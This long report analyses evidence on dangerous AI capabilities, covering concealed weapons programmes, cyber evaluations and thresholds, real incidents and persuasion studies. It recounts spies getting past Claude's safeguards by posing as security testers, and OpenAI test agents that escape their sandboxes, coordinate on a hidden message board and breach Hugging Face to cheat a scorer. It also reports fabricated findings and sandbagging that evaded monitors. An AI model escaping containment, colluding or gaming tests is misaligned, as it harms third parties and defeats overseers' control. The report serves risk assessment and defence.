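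Researchers can't run an experiment in which one government secretly builds a bomb with AI and another does so without it. They also don't know everything that intelligence agencies can detect, and publishing a list of what inspectors miss would help states hide their weapons programs.

If ordinary companies use AI to complete large engineering projects with far fewer specialists and outside purchases, and in far fewer months, a weapons programme might shrink in the same way. This would be indirect evidence of a smaller footprint, but not evidence that inspectors would overlook it.

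Researchers could help to fill that gap by working out what exposed each known programme and whether AI would have removed that sign. A programme revealed by an employee might have stayed secret longer with a smaller staff, but better design software would not have hidden traces of nuclear material from inspectors.

A blind exercise would give the most direct evidence because it would measure concealment rather than knowledge. Governments could give analysts realistic records of many industrial projects, some of which conceal a simulated weapons programme, and let AI help plan only some of the simulated programmes. They could then compare how often and how early the analysts found the programmes planned with AI and those planned without it. The analysts should have AI too, since real inspectors do. The exercise would have to be secret, and its results would apply only to the methods and models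 tested.

In August 2025, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* reported that the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic were building a tool to detect when AI provides nuclear weapons knowledge that someone could misuse. Such a tool could catch a user who asks about weapons, but it would be less likely to catch a state using AI to run a smaller and faster weapons project, because most of the state's questions could look like ordinary engineering.

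## Simulated network attacks: reliability and the Critical threshold

A cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers, so researchers can build a copy of a target and let an AI model attack it from start to finish. Nobody can do this for a secret nuclear weapons programme, so the evidence about cyberattacks is more direct. However, the copy may be much easier to break into than a real company.

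An attack on a company's network usually takes many steps. The attacker has to find the important machines, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and gain enough control to do damage. If every step has to work, even a small failure rate per step makes the whole attack much less likely to succeed. A model that completes each of 32 steps 98% of the time will finish about 52% of its attacks. At 90% per step, it will finish only about 3%, even though 90% would be an excellent score on most tests.

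As in the earlier worked example, retries and links between the steps would change these figures. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well at single tasks but fail when they must order the tasks or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the operational risk. This is odd, because a test that misses these failures should overestimate the risk.

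### The Last Ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a complete attack. Its 32 steps run from exploring a corporate network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

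AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first results from a model that finished the simulated attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, took over the network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, a success rate of 30%. It completed 22 steps on average, or 69% of the total, which is easy to mistake for its chance of success. The seven failed attempts must have stopped at around step 18 on average. The model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, which are self-contained exercises in exploiting a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Someone who saw only that score might have expected it to finish the longer attack far more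 often.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed this simulation before. Both versions had the same name, so a test result can become outdated even when the developer hasn't announced a new model.

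Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Two identical models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts each. The jump from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the success at Cooling Tower makes it more convincing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 2 successes in 10 in the first results, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and 3 in 10 in AISI's later report.

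Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The article describes a chart of AISI's results but doesn't give the number of complete takeovers. AISI does not appear to have published a result for GPT-6 Astra on The Last Ones.

### What the simulation leaves out

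AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the simulated network as small, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to get past the company's outer defences. No people or tools defend the network, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

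Defenders could make a large difference. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. They would fail to stop only about 19% of attacks, so a model that finishes 60% of undefended attacks would finish about 12% of defended ones. However, The Last Ones gives the model no reason to avoid detection, and it might behave more quietly if it had one.

Evasion may have improved more slowly than other skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at 52% of evasion tests and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, although Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. If this holds for real networks, scores on undefended simulations could rise a lot while the chance of getting past alert defenders rises much less.

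The simulation can also understate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. An attacker with enough money could exceed that limit.

AISI has also looked for evidence outside purpose-built simulations. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to search a staging copy of AISI's research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real problems. This shows that models can find weaknesses in systems that weren't built as tests. However, the staff were working on their own platform, so the exercise doesn't show how well an outsider would have done.

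### Success half the time or four times in five

AISI also measures cyber ability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time an expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

How capable a model seems can depend heavily on the success rate used to describe it. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours, and 80% of the time at tasks that take 40 minutes. Both "four-hour model" and "40-minute model" would be accurate descriptions. But the model would complete an attack made up of five four-hour tasks in a row only about 3% of the time, compared with about 33% for five 40-minute tasks. The four-hour figure shows what the model can sometimes do, while the 40-minute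 figure is a better guide to what an attacker could plan around.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate would make horizons nearly three times as long in a year, and the second nearly six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both trends, but AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

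The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. The task lengths are less certain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours.

Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, so the tasks were too easy to show where it would start to fail. It succeeded even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the allowance for The Last Ones. AISI keeps this limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones. With a higher limit, the best models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

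### When an unreliable model is still dangerous

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying many times, and attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model cost $85 per attempt and succeeded three times in ten, each takeover would cost about $280 on average. At one success in a hundred, it would cost $8,500, which an extortion gang might still find worthwhile.

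If a model always fails at the same point, a hundred attempts at $1.19 each may achieve no more than one, whatever the cause of the failure. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI couldn't tell whether models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

How reliable an AI must be to be dangerous also depends on the target. An attacker who wants to break into one well-run bank may get only a few tries, because a failed attempt can alert the bank's security staff. If any victim will do, the attacker can try 1,000 companies once each, and a 3% success rate would produce about 30 break-ins. An unreliable AI is therefore most dangerous when there are many similar victims and failure has few consequences.

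Repeated attempts are even better suited to finding software flaws. An attacker can usually search a private copy of the program, where nobody sees the failures. Once one attempt produces a working exploit (a way to use the flaw), the attacker can use it against everyone who runs the same program. A model could therefore be very dangerous even if it finds such a flaw only once in fifty tries, whereas a model controlling a live break-in has to succeed during the attack itself.

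Failed attempts can also help later ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress in the same system. If defenders clean up only part of the damage, the next attacker may not have to start from the beginning.

The same study shows how quickly the need for a skilled person has shrunk. In an earlier RAND experiment, people using the chatbots of August 2025 had up to eight hours for a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant uplift, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. When the researchers gave the same set to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model work on a computer by itself, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge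 in their instructions and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They didn't repeat the experiment with novices, but the inference is stronger than it would be in biology, because the model did the work instead of advising someone else. The inference is weaker for attacks on real companies. Like AISI, they want future tests to include active defenders, and they note that defenders may also benefit from AI.

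### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes such a model as one that can either develop working zero-day exploits for breaking into well-defended systems remotely, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.

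A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every level of severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A hardened system is one that people have specially protected against attack. High and Critical both involve zero-day exploits and strong defences, so they differ mainly in how many systems the model can attack and how little help it needs. A model that helps a skilled hacker break into one well-defended system could be High. To be Critical under the first condition, it would have to break into many such systems by itself.

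OpenAI doesn't set a success rate for either level. That makes sense for the first Critical condition, because an attacker needs to find an exploit only once. The omission matters more for the second, because a model that "can" carry out an attack might succeed nearly every time or once in a hundred attempts. OpenAI also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one has to be.

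A perfect record on The Last Ones wouldn't show that a model meets the Critical threshold, because the simulated network isn't hardened. It would be better evidence for High, since a model that reliably takes over weakly defended networks could let one attacker attack many companies at once.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), refers to internal tests from the previous few days and to expert assessments, but gives no scores. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

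On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

In its August announcement, OpenAI was taking the same kind of precaution that developers had taken over biological weapons. In September it declared that Astra met the threshold, and for that it needed evidence that the model could do what the threshold describes.

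Some of that evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of its five attempts takes control of the program, so Astra may have failed some attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but recalled a different one and used that to take control.

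OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This test provides better evidence about the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws, but it covers only one piece of software.

The most relevant evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the programs' source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety but couldn't offer ideas or steer its research.

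Astra took 29 hours to develop a working browser attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps a web page from controlling the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the machine. *Path to Astra* describes this attack as combining several flaws, while the system card mentions only one.

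### How well the evidence fits the threshold

OpenAI doesn't state which of the two conditions Astra met. In its summary, OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which closely matches the first condition.

The evidence is strongest for Astra's independence. Astra did the research without ideas from experts, and the main human contribution was noticing that the first browser wasn't fully protected. Astra can also clearly find zero-day flaws, because it did so in several different tests.

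The evidence for "many hardened" systems is less clear. OpenAI's experts describe in detail two successful attacks on hardened software. Irregular found that Astra could also attack other browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

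These findings may be consistent with OpenAI's. Irregular may require more protection before it calls a target "fully hardened", or its testers may have given Astra less time or fewer helper agents. Outsiders can't tell without the details of both sets of targets. Astra's failures may also understate its abilities, because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without monitors reliably detecting it. OpenAI had told the model to do this, so the finding isn't evidence that Astra held back against Irregular's targets.

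There is less public evidence for the second condition. Astra solved 9 of the 10 long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who could try only once would still have about a 40% risk of failure. The system card doesn't say that these scenarios involved hardened targets, so even a higher success rate wouldn't by itself have shown that Astra met this condition.

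The published tests also cover some of the steps to severe harm better than others. OpenAI assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs in each of three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in that costs the financial system billions of dollars. The browser and operating system tests show that Astra can save a great deal of expert work on finding flaws and writing exploits, but not that it could then stay hidden inside a bank or control the machinery in a power station.

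On a strict reading, the published evidence doesn't fully establish that Astra can attack "many" hardened critical systems. The decision still seems reasonable, because OpenAI treats its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Astra broke into two of the best-protected kinds of ordinary software within days. If OpenAI had waited for Astra to break into many critical systems too, it would have been developing the model in the meantime without the stronger safeguards that the Critical level requires.

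### Who checked the decision

OpenAI's own staff ran the browser and operating system tests, and the company made the designation. Irregular's results support the claim that Astra was much more capable than its predecessor. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", which is not the same as finding that Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical.

AISI also contributed a section to the system card, but that section covers how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning, not whether Astra met the cyber threshold.

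The makers of the affected software could also confirm whether the flaws that Astra found are real and how serious they are, because OpenAI sent them reports. The public can't ask them, because OpenAI has withheld the names of the products, since some users may not have installed a fix yet. Even if every maker confirmed its flaw, that would establish only that Astra had broken into those products, not how many other hardened systems it could break into.

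## Attacks on real systems: speed, scale and defence

The simulated networks in the previous section had no defenders, and the models attacked them because testers asked them to. Real attacks show how well models do against working organisations, and sometimes what they do without permission. But nobody reruns a real attack without the model, so it is hard to tell how much difference the model made. The public also hears only about attacks that somebody noticed, often from companies with an interest in how those attacks are described.

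### A spying campaign run by a few people and a model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack organisations in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into "a handful" of them.

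People chose the targets and built the software that split each attack into small tasks for Claude. They got past Claude's training by pretending to be security professionals running a legitimate test. Claude then explored the networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. Anthropic estimates that people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

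Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the tactical work to Claude, meaning the hands-on work rather than the choice of targets and goals. It based this on the number, speed and pattern of requests. The figure measures how the work was divided, not uplift. If ordinary scanning software could have done half of Claude's share, Claude saved the group much less than 80–90% of the labour.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Some of the passwords it claimed to have stolen didn't work, and some discoveries it called important were public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors would probably be a bigger problem for a novice, who might not know how to check for them.

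### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security experts were unconvinced. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for not publishing any indicators of compromise, the digital traces attackers leave behind, which other organisations could have used to check whether the same group had attacked them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. He meant that AI companies were using the story to get rules that would favour them.

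Anthropic may well benefit from a story about how capable its model is, although it also shows that spies got around the model's safeguards. The missing traces are a better reason for doubt than Anthropic's motives, because outsiders need those traces to confirm who the attackers were and how many break-ins succeeded.

Other critics questioned whether Claude added much. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that independent researchers thought AI agents, models that can take actions by themselves, didn't automate attacks significantly better than decades-old hacking tools. Beaumont pointed out that the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Anthropic itself reports that they relied overwhelmingly on common, freely available tools.

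Under Musheno's definition, using a familiar method against many more victims is enough for an attack to matter. But the baseline includes older tools, so if the same people could have attacked 30 organisations just as quickly with ordinary scripts, Claude gave them little uplift. Anthropic says Claude explored networks in a fraction of the time a human team would have needed, but doesn't describe a measured comparison.

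The researchers also doubted that agents could complete long tasks without human help. Later models have finished simulated 32-step attacks by themselves, so the objection no longer holds in general, though it may have been true of the Claude model the spies used. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That description fits Anthropic's evidence better than the company's headline word "AI-orchestrated", because people still approved the most important steps.

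### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Agents began getting out of the sandboxes on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

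Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

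The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator-level access to some of its systems. They obtained passwords and keys, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, reports no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models and datasets. The damage was far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

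OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. In late June, a security alert led staff to agents doing this during a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July.

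### Why the agents did it

The best evidence of the agents' motive is their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It suggests that their goal was to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

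OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents already knew how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly, so they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI didn't use such a scorer, so the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the codes.

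Soon after the incident, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI hadn't known it was hacking. Wijk and colleagues later concluded from the transcripts that the agents recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and they tended to help other agents.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of their inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they noted it. The three of them couldn't read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They caught it making errors, expect that they missed others, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. To check their data, they traced a random sample of messages back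 to the agents that sent them, and concluded that they had the transcripts behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. They had no comparable way to check the AI's reading of why agents acted as they did, so the number of agents is more trustworthy than the account of their motives.

### When the actor is the AI system

No person intended the break-in, but Musheno's definition doesn't require intent and allows the actor to be the AI system itself. A threat model that starts by listing the people who might misuse a model, as NIST recommends, would miss an attack like this.

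Some of the definition's other terms are harder to apply. A baseline without the model makes no sense when the model is the actor. Evaluators could instead compare the model with an earlier one in the same sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol took the same tests, and some of its agents also got into Hugging Face. They made up 5% of the agents involved, but that share doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with the research model, because it depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

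The constraints meant to stop these agents were also different: the sandbox, the monitoring and the staff who could end the test, rather than a lack of expertise. The agents' skill at finding unknown flaws got them past the sandbox. The monitoring and the staff failed to stop them largely because people misjudged the warnings, a mistake that a test of the model's abilities wouldn't reveal.

Propensity also matters more when an agent acts without a criminal directing it. A criminal already intends to attack, but an agent acting alone causes harm only if it tends to attack on its own. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents compromised systems outside their assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This reduces the number of attempts in the formula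 for expected harm but leaves each attempt's chance of success about the same. The model would be no less dangerous if used by someone who wanted to break into a company and could get around those instructions.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but these weren't. Once one agent posted a useful discovery, hundreds of others could use it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. Testing agents one at a time would have underestimated what the group could do.

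The agents also had help in climbing Musheno's ladder. OpenAI gave them computers, days of running time and the task of exploiting software. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because an outside process had ended them. The attack then slowed greatly, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. An AI system that can run only on its developer's computers is a much weaker actor than one that could get its own computers.

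### Speed

Speed means less time per attack. At the peak of the spying campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error the next day. The corrected rate is still more than a person could manage, but a simple script can also send several requests per second. A better measure would be the time from choosing a target to stealing its data, compared with how long a skilled team would take on the same target. Anthropic doesn't give either figure.

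The Hugging Face intrusion provides better evidence. The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems.

The 13 hours don't include the preparation. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July, just over three days before they got that far. Hundreds of agents were also working in parallel. If all 700 had worked for the full 13 hours, they would have put in 9,100 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. We can't tell how much of the attack's speed came from how quickly each agent worked and how much came from the number of agents.

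Nobody knows how long people would have taken to break into the same systems. Hugging Face could find out by hiring professional testers to attack a copy of its systems as they were in July, with some teams using agents and others using only ordinary tools.

### Scale

The spying campaign's strongest evidence is for an increase in scale, meaning more attacks or more targets at once. Claude explored several targets at the same time and kept the work on each one separate. In Anthropic's example, an operator who spent ten minutes for every hour of Claude's work could have supervised about six break-ins at once, at least at that stage.

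However, a government can also attack 30 organisations by employing more people. To show uplift, Anthropic would need to compare the number of targets per operator with what similar groups managed before, but it doesn't report how many operators there were. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded, and we don't know whether people would have succeeded more often without AI.

Many agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which had one main victim. They also misused a few accounts and an application belonging to other people, mostly as intermediate steps in the attack. The incident shows that software can do the work of a large team. Although these agents didn't do so, that much work could someday go toward attacking hundreds of companies at once.

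### Access

Access means that new actors can carry out attacks. Neither event shows that a novice can now break into a well-run company. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced, professional group that built its own software to direct Claude. Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups can now "potentially" carry out such attacks is a prediction. RAND's experiment with Claude Code is stronger evidence about novices, though it didn't involve real companies.

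Hugging Face says in its disclosure that such tools lower the cost of a sustained attack, but gives no figures. OpenAI expects criminals and spies to adopt groups of agents soon. This is plausible, but the main model in the July attack was never public, and few attackers could afford to run tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in its tests.

The July attack does show a different kind of access, because the new actor was the AI system. Before then, a company could reasonably assume that a sophisticated attack needed continuous human direction. OpenAI now advises organisations to drop that assumption.

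### What defenders gained

Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, which is how the company first noticed the attack. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attackers had done, which passwords and keys they had touched, and which actions were decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later timeline that covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups.

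The time saved is the company's estimate and was not measured in a controlled comparison, but it is believable because people are slow at sorting through logs. It is less clear that the AI's answers were as good as those of human analysts would have been. Wijk and colleagues used AI for similar work and often found its judgement poor, although they thought they could not have completed their investigation in the time available without it.

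Faster analysis also doesn't help until someone responds to the first warning. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day. This suggests that slow human response was part of the problem.

Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. The attacking agents had no such restrictions. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready before they need one, but it doesn't conclude that companies should remove their safeguards.

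Defenders can also use AI to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. According to CSIS, the systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

These are real defensive results, but at least seven flaws were left without a patch. An attacker needs only a flaw, while a defender also has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and get people to install it. But one good patch can protect everyone who installs it. The two totals don't show which side gains more, or how many of the flaws human experts would have found in the same time.

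### Should defensive benefits count?

One view is that people should judge a capability by its net effect. If a model helps attackers find flaws but helps defenders fix many more, companies may become safer overall, and calling the capability dangerous could lead a developer to withhold something that prevents harm. Anthropic makes a similar argument for continuing to release Claude, saying that the abilities the spies misused are also useful for defence and that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. Musheno wants policymakers to get these tools to defenders before attackers have them, rather than restrict them too much.

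The opposing view is that the capability remains dangerous even where defenders gain more from it. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital, the hospital is no better off because a bank used the same model to repair its own software. Developers also need to know what a model can do for an attacker to design safeguards, and a favourable net effect could hide that.

An example with invented numbers shows why the net effect is hard to judge. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and 10% succeed. A model then doubles the success rate against organisations without AI defences and halves it against those with them.

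| Situation | Attacks on organisations with AI defences | Attacks on organisations without them | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 800, of which 10% succeed | 200, of which 10% succeed | 100 |
| After the model, same targets | 800, of which 5% succeed | 200, of which 20% succeed | 80 |
| After attackers switch to easier targets | 400, of which 5% succeed | 600, of which 20% succeed | 140 |

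At first the net effect is good, though organisations without AI defences suffer twice as many break-ins as before. Once attackers notice who is poorly protected, the net effect becomes bad, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. It could become good again if more organisations adopted the defences. Timing also matters, because attackers can use a new model immediately, while a hospital may take months to install a patch.

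Net effect is therefore a poor test of whether a capability is dangerous, because it depends on who uses the model and how quickly they adapt. It is better to call a capability dangerous if it materially helps attackers, as Musheno does, and to consider the benefits to defenders when deciding who should have access. Musheno also suggests controlling access to highly capable cyber models and giving defenders secure access. A developer could, for example, vet incident responders in advance and give them a version of a model that will analyse real attack logs. This would have spared Hugging Face its search for another model during an emergency, without giving everyone the same help.

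## Persuasion: a strong skill and a disputed pathway

Few people dispute that AI models are good at persuading people, but two leading developers disagree about whether this skill leads to severe harm. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Their criteria are fairly similar, so the disagreement comes mostly from how each company judges the pathway from persuasion to severe harm.

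### Better than debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

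The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's opinions compared with that unrelated chat, and how much further the AI models shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

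The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Among both humans and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. An earlier set of studies with nearly 77,000 people in Britain found the same pattern, according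 to Scientific American.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21p more on average than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5p and 11.6p. The 15p gap between the AI and the canvassers is more certain. However, giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision, and the canvassers might have done better in person.

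### What holds a persuader back

Good one-to-one persuasion takes a lot of a skilled person's time. AI clearly reduces the need for that time, but a persuader also has to reach people, keep their attention, earn enough trust to be believed, and change their minds for long enough to matter.

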